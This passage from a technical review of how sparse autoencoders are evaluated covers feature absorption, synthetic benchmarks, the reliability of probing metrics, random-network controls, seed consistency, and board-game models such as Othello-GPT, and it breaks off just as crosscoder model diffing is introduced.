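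### Why sparsity can favour the wrong features

An SAE can also learn wrong directions when there is no overlap at all. Take two perpendicular features, a parent p and a child c, each with strength 1. The parent is on by itself in 30% of inputs and together with its child in another 10%. The child never occurs alone. Two dictionaries can reconstruct every input perfectly:

| Input | Share of inputs | Active latents, true dictionary | Active latents, merged dictionary |
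|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 60% | none | none |
| Parent alone | 30% | p | p |
| Parent and child | 10% | p and c | p + c |
| L0 | | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The true dictionary has an L0 of 0.4 + 0.1, or 0.5. The merged dictionary replaces the child's latent with one that writes both directions, so only one latent is needed when both features are on. This lowers the L0 to 0.3 + 0.1, or 0.4. Training that rewards sparsity will therefore favor the merged dictionary. A penalty on the latents' values has the same effect. If every decoder direction must have length 1, the merged latent needs a value of √2, and the average penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.44.

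An ordinary encoder can produce this pattern. The parent's latent computes ReLU(p·a − c·a), which is 1 when only the parent is on and 0 when the child is also on. The merged latent computes ReLU(c·a). So the parent's latent has exactly the right direction but doesn't fire on a quarter of the inputs where the parent is on.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this problem feature absorption, because the child's latent absorbs the parent's direction. They first produced it with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. One feature was on in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. When the four were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. They then made one of the rarer features occur only with the common one, at the same 5% rate. The SAE learned the merged solution for that pair and still recovered the other two features.

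They also looked for absorption in language models, using a word's first letter as the property because its true value is never in doubt. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a latent seemed to represent "starts with S" and had an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on the word "short". Another latent, which fired on variants of "short", contained some of the "starts with S" direction. Switching that latent off had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to give the first letter. When they first removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect.

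Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in SAEs with more latents and in those with lower L0. Their measure probably understates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latent doesn't activate at all and one other latent clearly takes its place.

Absorption may explain some of the differences between SAE types on the synthetic benchmark, where two thirds of the features belong to parent-child hierarchies. The first few latents of a Matryoshka SAE have to reconstruct the activation alone, so a parent's latent among them can't turn off when the child is on, because there may be no latent for the child in that group. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs don't have this constraint. Both had a higher F1 (0.82) at an L0 of 20 than at 25, which *SynthSAEBench* attributes to absorption. This makes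 sense, since a merged dictionary needs fewer active latents than the true one, and an SAE that has to use more will activate some unnecessarily.

A different distortion occurs when an SAE has too few latents. Suppose that the SAE in the example above has room for the parent's latent but not the child's, and that the latent always fires at strength 1. The direction with the lowest error is then the average of the inputs where the parent is active, p + ¼c, which has a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the true direction. An SAE with 4,096 latents has too few for the benchmark's 16,384 features, so this distortion is common. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a blog post by one of the benchmark's creators, describes training a decoder of that size with the true feature strengths as input, which rules out encoder errors, and reports an MCC of only about 0.87.

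### Does probing accuracy track recovery?

Researchers cannot compute MCC and F1 for a real language model, so they compare SAEs by indirect measures, usually those in *SAEBench* (2025), whose eight evaluations include sparse probing. With synthetic data, they can check whether an SAE that scores better on such a measure also recovers the features better.

Chanin published this check in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026). He trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench-16k, using the five types at seven values of L0 from 15 to 45. For comparison, he added an "oracle" whose 4,096 latents had the true directions and strengths of the most common features, so its MCC and F1 are exactly 1. He also made three deliberately bad SAEs, two with random weights and one with its decoder directions shuffled among the latents.

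He then wrote 92 yes-or-no probing tasks. The simplest were to detect whether a particular feature was on. Others combined two or three features, such as whether features 17 and 1,098 were both on, because human concepts may not correspond to single features. Some tasks used only the 4,096 most common features, which Chanin assumed the SAEs would learn. Tasks that used only rarer features served as a control, since accuracy on them should be unrelated to an SAE's quality.

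For each task type, Chanin ranked the 35 SAEs by probing accuracy and again by MCC, then computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. This correlation is +1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Probing task | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common feature | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Combination of common features | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
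| Combination of common and rare features | +0.55 | +0.65 | +0.82 |
| One rare feature (control) | +0.01 | +0.23 | +0.19 |
| Combination of rare features (control) | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |

So SAEs with better probing scores tended to have better directions, and the controls mostly behaved as they should. The correlations with F1 were weaker, between −0.22 and +0.52 for tasks involving common features. Chanin points out that a probe sets its own threshold for each latent, so a latent that also fires weakly at the wrong times can still give a good probe despite its lower F1.

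Probing accuracy was much less useful for telling good SAEs apart. With k = 16 and one common feature, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99, while their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Absorption can cause this. In the parent-and-child example, a probe for the parent misses a quarter of the positive inputs when it uses one latent, but classifies every input correctly when it uses both. A larger k lets the probe compensate for the SAE's mistakes, so they no longer lower its accuracy.

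It is also odd that probing accuracy tracks MCC at all. The probe uses only the latents' values, which come from the encoder, whereas MCC depends only on the decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so that each latent had another latent's direction. Probing accuracy with five latents was 0.881 before and after. The shuffling would not change MCC either, because the matching ignores which latent a direction came from. The correlation in the table therefore depends on the encoder and decoder improving together, as they usually do in SAEs, and it could disappear for an SAE trained in a new way.

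The result also depends on the data. Chanin repeated the test on three variants of the benchmark, with nine SAEs on each, including the oracle and the bad ones. For one common feature at k = 16, the correlation was always positive. But the control failed on two variants. The correlation for rare features rose to +0.73 when every feature fired 1.5 times as often, and to +0.67 when the strengths varied more. He suggests that a probe can detect a rare feature through the latents of other features that tend to occur with it, if the rare feature fires often enough.

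Chanin found that the number of datasets made a large difference on real language-model SAEs, where he could measure only consistency. With k = 1 and SAEBench's original five datasets, two SAEs had to differ by at least 0.035 in accuracy for the gap to be meaningful. With the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected, 0.004 was enough. He considers this larger version the most reliable of the measures he tested, though it still did not reliably separate SAEs of the same type with slightly different settings.

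Two other SAEBench measures did much worse. Both switch latents off and record the effect on a probe:

- Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe that has learned to confuse two properties, such as profession and gender. It switches off the N latents most closely associated with the unwanted property and measures how much of the confusion disappears. At the usual N of 10, the correlation with MCC was +0.65, but the perfect oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. At N = 500 the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores.
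- Targeted probe perturbation switches off the latents that matter most to a probe for one class, such as one profession, and checks that probes for the other classes suffer less. At N = 10 its correlation with MCC was −0.03 for common features and +0.42 for the rare ones that were supposed to be a control.

With N = 500, both scores also fell as SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained longer. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using these scores. His ground truth comes from a benchmark he helped create, but he also helped create SAEBench, so he had no obvious reason to make its measures look bad.

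### What failure on synthetic data implies

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test. SAEs assume that activations are sums of sparse, linear features, and in this dataset they are. An SAE design that fails here has "little hope" on a real language model, while one that succeeds might still fail there. They also conclude that the bottleneck is in the SAEs and their training, since SAEs do badly even when the features are linear by construction. This is their answer to a common defence of SAEs, that they do badly on language models because the real features aren't linear. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that the SAEs are one source of error, and features that aren't linear could be another.

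The lower-bound argument also requires the synthetic data to be no harder than real data, which nobody can verify. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how many features a language model has, how much they overlap or how deep their hierarchies go, and they made the benchmark difficult on purpose. Such choices can greatly affect the results. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes a more crowded test, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67–73% of the variance in that test but recovered almost none of the features.

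Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend their settings by noting that several patterns known from language models also appear in their data. For example, Matryoshka SAEs do well on probing despite mediocre reconstruction, and Matching Pursuit SAEs do the opposite. These similarities concern how existing designs rank, and it is less clear that an improvement on the benchmark will carry over to language models.

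In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 ran repeated rounds of experiments on the benchmark, with occasional human suggestions. It raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, level with the logistic regression probes, and the best MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. One of the changes was an encoder that estimates the latents, then corrects the estimate once using what the reconstruction left out. More than three corrections gave better reconstructions but worse recovery of the known features, much as with Matching Pursuit. On language models, this encoder seemed to break at the setting that worked best on synthetic data, and at weaker settings any gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The post's author suspects that some of the improvement came from tuning to this dataset.

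A more basic objection is that some real features may not be single directions. A model could, for instance, represent the days of the week as seven points on a circle, which takes two dimensions. An SAE might cover the circle with several latents, each active on one stretch of it. MCC and F1 as defined here would not apply, because there would be no single planted direction to compare the latents with. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their data leaves out such cases, and anything about real networks that nobody has thought to model. They propose building synthetic datasets on competing assumptions about features and checking which datasets make SAEs train most like they do on language models.

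## Random dictionaries and untrained networks as controls

Synthetic data show whether a tool finds features that are there. Researchers can also run a negative control, which checks what the tool reports when there is nothing to find. The only ground truth this requires is that some part of the system has learned nothing. If the tool still gives a good result, something other than learned features must have produced it.

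In a famous negative control from neuroscience, Bennett and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scan with methods common at the time. The analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict emotional situations. It had tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests, and 1,000 tests of pure noise at a 5% error rate give about 50 false positives.

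*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on a BERT model with random weights. Some components of the model's activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove such weak correlations. Chance is the wrong baseline in the harder cases, where a tool scores far above chance on a trained network but no better than it does on a randomised one.

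For SAEs, researchers have randomised either the dictionary or the language model.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Anton Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. They built three baselines that restrict either the encoder or the decoder:

- **Frozen decoder:** Each latent gets a random direction that never changes. The encoder learns as usual.
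- **Frozen encoder:** The encoder's weights stay random, so each latent responds to a random direction in the activations. The decoder learns as usual.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** Both parts learn, but each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. It can turn by at most 37 degrees.

The frozen decoder baseline used random directions with a spread similar to that of the real activations, because this worked better than sampling directions uniformly. The other two baselines used uniform sampling.

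They compared the baselines with fully trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, using three measures besides reconstruction. One was sparse probing on tasks from SAEBench. Another was automated interpretation, in which a language model reads up to 15 texts that strongly activate a latent and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second copy of the model then uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate the latent. Half of the texts do, so guessing gives a score of 0.5.

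The remaining measure was causal editing. The researchers took a statement such as "Paris is in France" and replaced some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit made the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak. The score was the average of two success rates, one for changing the chosen fact and one for leaving the others unchanged.

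These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretation, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Some latents in the frozen SAEs had quite abstract descriptions, such as expressions about future events and deadlines.

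Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but no single baseline did so on every measure. Their headline figure for probing comes from the frozen decoder, and the one for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder. In their significance tests, which used three training runs per SAE, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing. Three runs may be too few to detect a difference in the other comparisons.

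Automated interpretation and probing use only the encoder's output, so an SAE with a frozen decoder can score well on both because its encoder has learned something. Freezing the encoder is a stricter test for these measures, and the SAE did worse when its encoder was frozen, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 on automated interpretation. Its probing accuracy of 0.64 was still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this above-chance accuracy to lucky matches among the SAE's tens of thousands of latents.

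The latents in the soft-frozen decoder could have learned a good deal about the features without matching them exactly. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to reach a given feature's exact direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Requiring a similarity of at least 0.95 to the starting point reduces the possible similarity to the feature from 0.6 to 0.31. With that stricter limit, probing accuracy was 0.64 and the editing score was 0.68, which is better evidence that these measures don't require accurate directions.

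On the editing test, an edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it fails to alter the chosen fact but leaves the others intact. At the other two layers tested, one in each language model, the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51–0.53 and the baselines 0.48–0.52. These scores may be similar only because none of the edits worked.

In the study's crowded synthetic test, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the planted features despite their high explained variance. TopK SAEs, which activate a fixed number of latents on each input, did much better. That advantage did not carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where frozen TopK SAEs were again competitive with the trained TopK SAE. The ranking of SAE types may also depend on the settings or the measure, since Matryoshka SAEs came last on SynthSAEBench data in this study but first in the benchmark's own tests.

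Korznikov and colleagues recommend a protocol for anyone who proposes a new SAE design:

1. Train all three baselines with the same data and settings as the new SAE.
2. Evaluate them on every measure used to argue that the new SAE has learned meaningful features.
3. Repeat the training with several random seeds if possible, to check that the differences are stable.
4. Report the difference on each measure separately instead of giving a single pass or fail.

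Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so the three baselines add roughly 36 hours per seed.

### SAEs on untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead and trained ordinary SAEs on it. In one version, they replaced all the weights of Pythia transformers with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. A second version did the same but kept the trained token embeddings. A third used the weights from before training.

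Automated interpretation was measured by marking tokens in a text and asking a language model whether the marks fit a latent's description. In the largest Pythia model, the AUCs for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. In small models, such as the one with 70 million weights, the randomised versions did worse, which agrees with earlier work on one-layer transformers.

Heap and colleagues also tested a trained model that received a fresh random vector each time a token appeared, so the same token had no consistent representation. Its AUC was close to chance. The scoring procedure therefore does not give every SAE a high score, and the other randomised models must have kept something interpretable from the text.

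Some of that structure can survive a random layer. Suppose a token's vector is x₁d₁ + x₂d₂, a weighted sum of two feature directions. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives x₁(Wd₁) + x₂(Wd₂). This changes the directions but keeps the strengths x₁ and x₂, so an SAE still receives a sparse sum. A random network may also create apparent sparsity. When Heap and colleagues passed unstructured random numbers through a small untrained network, an SAE could describe the outputs almost as sparsely as those from sparse inputs. They did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

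The trained and randomised models did produce different kinds of latents. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely a latent's activation is spread over different tokens. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained model but tended to stay low in the randomised models, so most of their latents responded to one or a few tokens. A latent for a single word is easy to describe and predict, which helps explain the good interpretation scores. However, high entropy alone does not show that a latent is abstract, because the model with fresh random vectors also had high entropy.

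An interpretable latent may therefore represent a property of the input text rather than something the network learned. Such a latent is not necessarily an error. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network still performs a simple computation, which the SAE might describe faithfully. To find out what training added, a researcher has to compare the result with one from a randomised network.

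*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends making this comparison a formal test. If training made no difference, a trained network would have a 1 in 21 chance of scoring higher than 20 randomised ones, so outscoring all 20 is significant at the 5% level. The test takes little compute for a probe, but for an SAE it requires training 20 more dictionaries.

### Agreement between training runs

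If a network has one true set of features and SAEs recover it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that set their initial weights.

They paired the latents of the two SAEs the way MCC pairs latents with features, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

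SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents, and SAEs with about 33,000 latents on a 160-million-weight Pythia model shared 42%. About 35% of the latents in one Pythia SAE had no counterpart in any of eight others. Agreement fell with more latents and rose with longer training. It was higher for standard ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs, and earlier studies had found more than 90% agreement with small ReLU SAEs.

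Latents without a counterpart were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, but its similarity to the latent paired with it in the other SAE was 0.10. A single training run can therefore miss interpretable latents that another run finds.

Two runs can disagree even when every latent is correct. Suppose a network has 100 features, and an SAE has room for 40. If two runs each perfectly learn a random 40 features, they will share 16 on average, or 40% of each dictionary. Both dictionaries are correct but incomplete. The disagreement does show that one run can't be treated as a full list of the network's features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a universal list.

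Later work found more regularity. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that stable latents, which reappear across runs, account for most of the reconstruction. In its synthetic experiment, different runs recovered the same low-dimensional subspace but divided it into latents differently. For example, if a model represents the days of the week on a circle, two SAEs could place their latents at different points on that circle. Both would recover the plane containing the circle, but their individual latents would differ.

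*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) argues that researchers should routinely measure agreement between runs. It reports a similarity of 0.80 between paired directions from different TopK runs on a language model, but this is an average, so it is not comparable with the 30% of latents above a threshold. In its synthetic test, agreement between runs was a good guide to the recovery of true features. Agreement can't guarantee recovery, though, because in the parent-and-child example of absorption the merged dictionary has the lower loss, so every run could learn the same wrong directions.

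### Weak metrics and useful dictionaries

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concludes in one version of its abstract that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the version on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, it concludes only that current metrics cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The second conclusion fits the evidence better. If people who guess do as well in an exam as people who studied, the exam is bad, but those who studied may still know the subject. Heap and colleagues likewise do not claim that SAEs learn no more from trained transformers than from random ones.

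As of October 2026, there appears to be no published rebuttal of Korznikov and colleagues' study, and nobody seems to have run such controls on crosscoders. Korznikov and colleagues say the same protocol would apply but that they have not tried it. Each crosscoder latent has a separate decoder direction for each layer or model, so a frozen-decoder baseline would have to fix all of these directions at random values. The closest existing check may be in *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which uses crosscoders to compare a language model at different stages of training. It trains the crosscoders with three random seeds and reports averages of measures such as L0 and reconstruction quality. Those averages could be the same whether or not the three runs found the same latents.

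## Board-game models and tasks whose variables are known

Board games are a convenient source of networks that, unlike randomised ones, have learned something researchers can specify. A network that predicts legal moves well probably has to track the board, and a short program can work out the exact board from the list of moves, so researchers know the value of every board variable at every move. But they train the network in the ordinary way, so they don't know beforehand whether it represents those variables or, if it does, which directions it uses for them.

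### Reading an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can therefore change colour several times during a game.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Othello-GPT learned to predict the next move from the previous moves alone, without being shown the board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

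Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% error rate on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 25.4% on the untrained network. They concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form. That would have been a clear exception to the hypothesis that features are directions.

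Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels, calling a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
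| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The difference follows from simple algebra. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black when m × t = 1, which happens at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). On a plot of m against t, each colour occupies two diagonally opposite corners, so no straight line separates black from white. A linear probe can still recognise empty squares, which make up about 53% of the total. If it guessed the colour of the rest, its overall accuracy would be about 76%, close to what the linear probes achieved. A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication itself, and control tasks try to measure this kind of contribution from the probe.

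Both studies also checked whether the network uses the board to choose its moves. They picked a disc, edited the activations to represent it as the other colour, and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Without an edit, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors per position. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at every layer, which reduced the errors to 0.10. Li and colleagues used a more complicated method, which adjusts the activations step by step until the nonlinear probe's output matches the altered board, and reduced the errors to 0.12. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

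The black and white labels were correct for every square, but the network represents the board from the perspective of the player about to move. In hindsight this makes sense, because the rules for a legal move are then the same for both players. Anyone who had stopped at the linear probes would have wrongly attributed their poor results to the network instead of the labels.

The network also represents which discs the latest move flipped, information that a list of board squares leaves out. Nanda and colleagues found directions for these discs, and linear probes identified them with an F1 of up to 0.97. Subtracting the "flipped" direction made the network choose moves much as if the flip hadn't happened, with 0.49 errors instead of 1.69. So even in a game with simple rules, the network has features beyond the variables people think of first.

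### Scoring SAEs on chess and Othello boards

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, tested whether SAEs can find the board variables without labels. They used Othello-GPT and a chess network with the same architecture. The chess network learned from 16 million human games and predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. For each of the two games, they trained more than 500 SAEs on activations from the sixth layer. They took activations only from points where white was about to move, so "mine" always meant white.

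Their list of known properties had one entry for each piece type on each square. That makes 768 properties in chess, such as "white knight on f3", and 128 in Othello. They defined two scores:

- **Coverage:** Treat each latent as a detector that is on when its value exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum. For each property, find the latent with the highest F1. Coverage is the average of these F1 scores over all properties.
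- **Board reconstruction:** Using 1,000 games, label each latent with every property that holds at least 95% of the time when the latent is on. In 1,000 other games, predict that a property holds whenever a latent with that label is on. The score is the F1 of the predicted boards.

Coverage and board reconstruction can differ widely. Suppose "my disc on c3" is true in 40 out of 100 positions, and four latents each fire on a different ten of those 40 and nowhere else. Each latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4, and so is the coverage of this property. Together the four latents fire on all 40 positions, so board reconstruction is perfect for this property.

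These are the best scores for each method:

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Unlike automated interpretation, board reconstruction clearly separates trained networks from untrained ones. SAEs with 8,192 latents also did better on it than those with 4,096, although the two sizes looked equally good on two older measures, L0 and how well the network predicted moves from the reconstructed activations. The linear probes recovered almost the whole board from the original activations, so even the best SAEs lost some of that information, especially in chess.

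The Othello coverage score may be misleadingly low. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, used the same evaluation software and noticed that it averages over 192 properties but doesn't score the 64 for empty squares, so no SAE can get more than 128/192, or 0.67. If this also applies to the 0.52 published in 2024, the corrected figure is 0.78. The linear probes scored 0.99, so the limit can't have applied to them.

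Results also depend heavily on the type of SAE. Cao and colleagues compared eight designs on Othello-GPT, all with an L0 of roughly 180 to 260, and found reconstruction scores from 0.46 to 0.94. According to the title of an early report from 2024, SAEs find only 9 of 180 board features. A poor result from a single SAE is therefore weak evidence about SAEs in general.

### Supervised dictionaries as a reference

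The linear probes in the chess and Othello tests show how much information is available, but they can't reconstruct an activation. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) built a dictionary from known variables and used it as a reference for evaluating SAEs.

Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues had already traced the main steps, in which the model detects which name occurs twice and where, then copies the other name. Makelov and colleagues therefore described each sentence by three variables: the indirect object, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

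The direction for a value such as "indirect object = Mary" is the average activation over all sentences with that value minus the average over all sentences. If the overall average is (2, 1) and the averages for Mary and John are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the directions are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). To change John to Mary, the experimenter subtracts John's direction and adds Mary's, which adds (2, 0) to the activation. The reconstruction of an activation is the overall average plus one direction for each of the three variables. The method provides a partial check on the choice of variables, because the directions for a variable that is not linearly detectable shrink to zero as the amount of data grows.

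Makelov and colleagues first confirmed that this dictionary worked, then applied three tests to SAEs:

1. **Approximation:** Replace the activations with their reconstructions and measure how strongly the model still prefers the right name. Then remove the reconstructions and check that the preference disappears.
2. **Control:** Edit one variable by changing at most two latents. Check that the model predicts the same name as it would with activations from a sentence where that variable really is different.
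3. **Interpretability:** Measure by F1 how well each latent's firing matches a value of one of the variables, or a simple combination of values.

An SAE could pass the control test without separating the variables. If it had a separate latent for every combination of names and order, it could make any edit by swapping one latent. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the original reconstruction each edit removed.

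Standard SAEs trained on sentences from the task did well on approximation, but those trained on general web text did not. On control, even the task-trained standard SAEs were clearly worse than the supervised dictionary. Two newer designs, TopK SAEs and gated SAEs, came close to it. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent is on and how strong it is. An SAE with frozen random decoder directions did much worse, so this test depends on what the SAE has learned. Many latents had clear interpretations, with F1 scores above 0.8.

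The good control results relied on knowledge that an ordinary SAE user wouldn't have. Makelov and colleagues trained the successful SAEs only on sentences from this one task, and they set the TopK SAEs to use three latents per activation because the supervised dictionary uses three. In an earlier version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) concluded that SAEs control the model less well than supervised features. The later result shows that some SAE designs can do better under favourable conditions.

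### When an SAE misses a known variable

If an SAE has no latent for a known variable, the SAE may have failed to find it, or the network may not represent it. Telling these apart requires evidence from outside the SAE.

There is strong evidence that Othello models use the state of each board square. Linear probes can read it, and edits along the probes' directions change the models' moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that when the researchers deleted the two directions a probe used for a square and trained a new probe, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than random guessing among three options. They conclude that the network has no second copy of the board, though a linear probe could not detect a nonlinear one. An SAE whose latents leave a square unreadable has therefore lost information the network uses.

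*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) makes it harder to fault an SAE for lacking a separate latent for each square. Lee and colleagues rebuilt the 192 board directions from shared parts. Their probe learned a 52-dimensional vector for each square, a two-dimensional vector for each of "mine", "yours" and "empty", and a rule for combining them. It reached 99% accuracy with 58% as many parameters as separate linear probes. A standard compression method that ignores the squares and colours reached only 85% with the same number of parameters. Lee and colleagues don't claim that Othello-GPT itself uses this structure, but they ask whether some SAE latents might correspond to interactions between such parts. Those latents would not raise an SAE's coverage score.

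The board also fits poorly with the assumption that features are sparse. On average, 47% of its squares are occupied, so a dictionary with one latent per disc needs about 30 active latents per position. Training that rewards sparsity may instead produce latents for common groups of discs, just as it produces the merged latent in the parent-and-child example. Such a dictionary would have low coverage even if it could reconstruct every board.

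An SAE may miss other variables because the network itself does not represent them. The chess tests also included strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned, meaning that moving it would expose the king to attack. Coverage varied widely among these properties. A low score for pins is weak evidence about the SAE unless probes and edits show that the network tracks pins. Karvonen and colleagues left strategy out of the Othello tests because a network can learn to predict random legal moves without distinguishing good moves from bad ones.

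The indirect-object task is a case where the SAE is at fault. In their 2024 version, Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs tended to learn only the stronger of two variables, even when the difference in strength was slight and the model's answer depended on both. They call this feature occlusion. SAEs also split variables with only two values, such as the order of the names, into many latents without clear meanings. Both problems also appeared in simple artificial data, which supports attributing them to the SAEs.

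Conversely, it is also risky to infer that a network uses a variable because a tool finds it. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes to tell whether the latest move was legal, and the probes were right 89% of the time. Othello-GPT had never seen an illegal move in training, so the probes may have detected only unusual activations. Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to future work. Even the board may not be necessary for every prediction. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game, the network often identified all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Edits to the board still changed the network's moves at that stage of the game, so it may combine the board with simpler shortcuts.

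One network can also represent the same variable along different directions. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained a network on a mix of ordinary Othello and a version with scrambled move tokens. The directions for the same square in the two versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.03. Rotating one set of directions onto the other raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for the best rotation of random directions. An SAE for this network might need two latents for "my disc on c3", and both would score poorly on a test that matches each variable to a single latent.

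When the games shared their tokens but had different rules, however, directions from one game changed the board in the other almost as well as that game's own directions did. Chawla and colleagues also trained separate networks on each game. Because the games' rules differ in a known way, pairs of these networks would be suitable for testing whether a crosscoder can separate shared features from model-exclusive ones.

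## Crosscoders comparing a base model with its chat version

Developers usually make a chat model by first training a base model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further, with far less computation, on material such as examples of good conversations. Comparing the internals of the two models to see what changed is a form of model diffing. It appeals to safety researchers because many behaviours they care about, such as refusing dangerous requests or flattering the user, emerge or change during fine-tuning. The changes should also be easier to understand than the whole model.

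Researchers can use crosscoders to look for differences between a base model and its chat version, but they have no list of the true differences to check the results against.

### The encoder, the decoders and the loss

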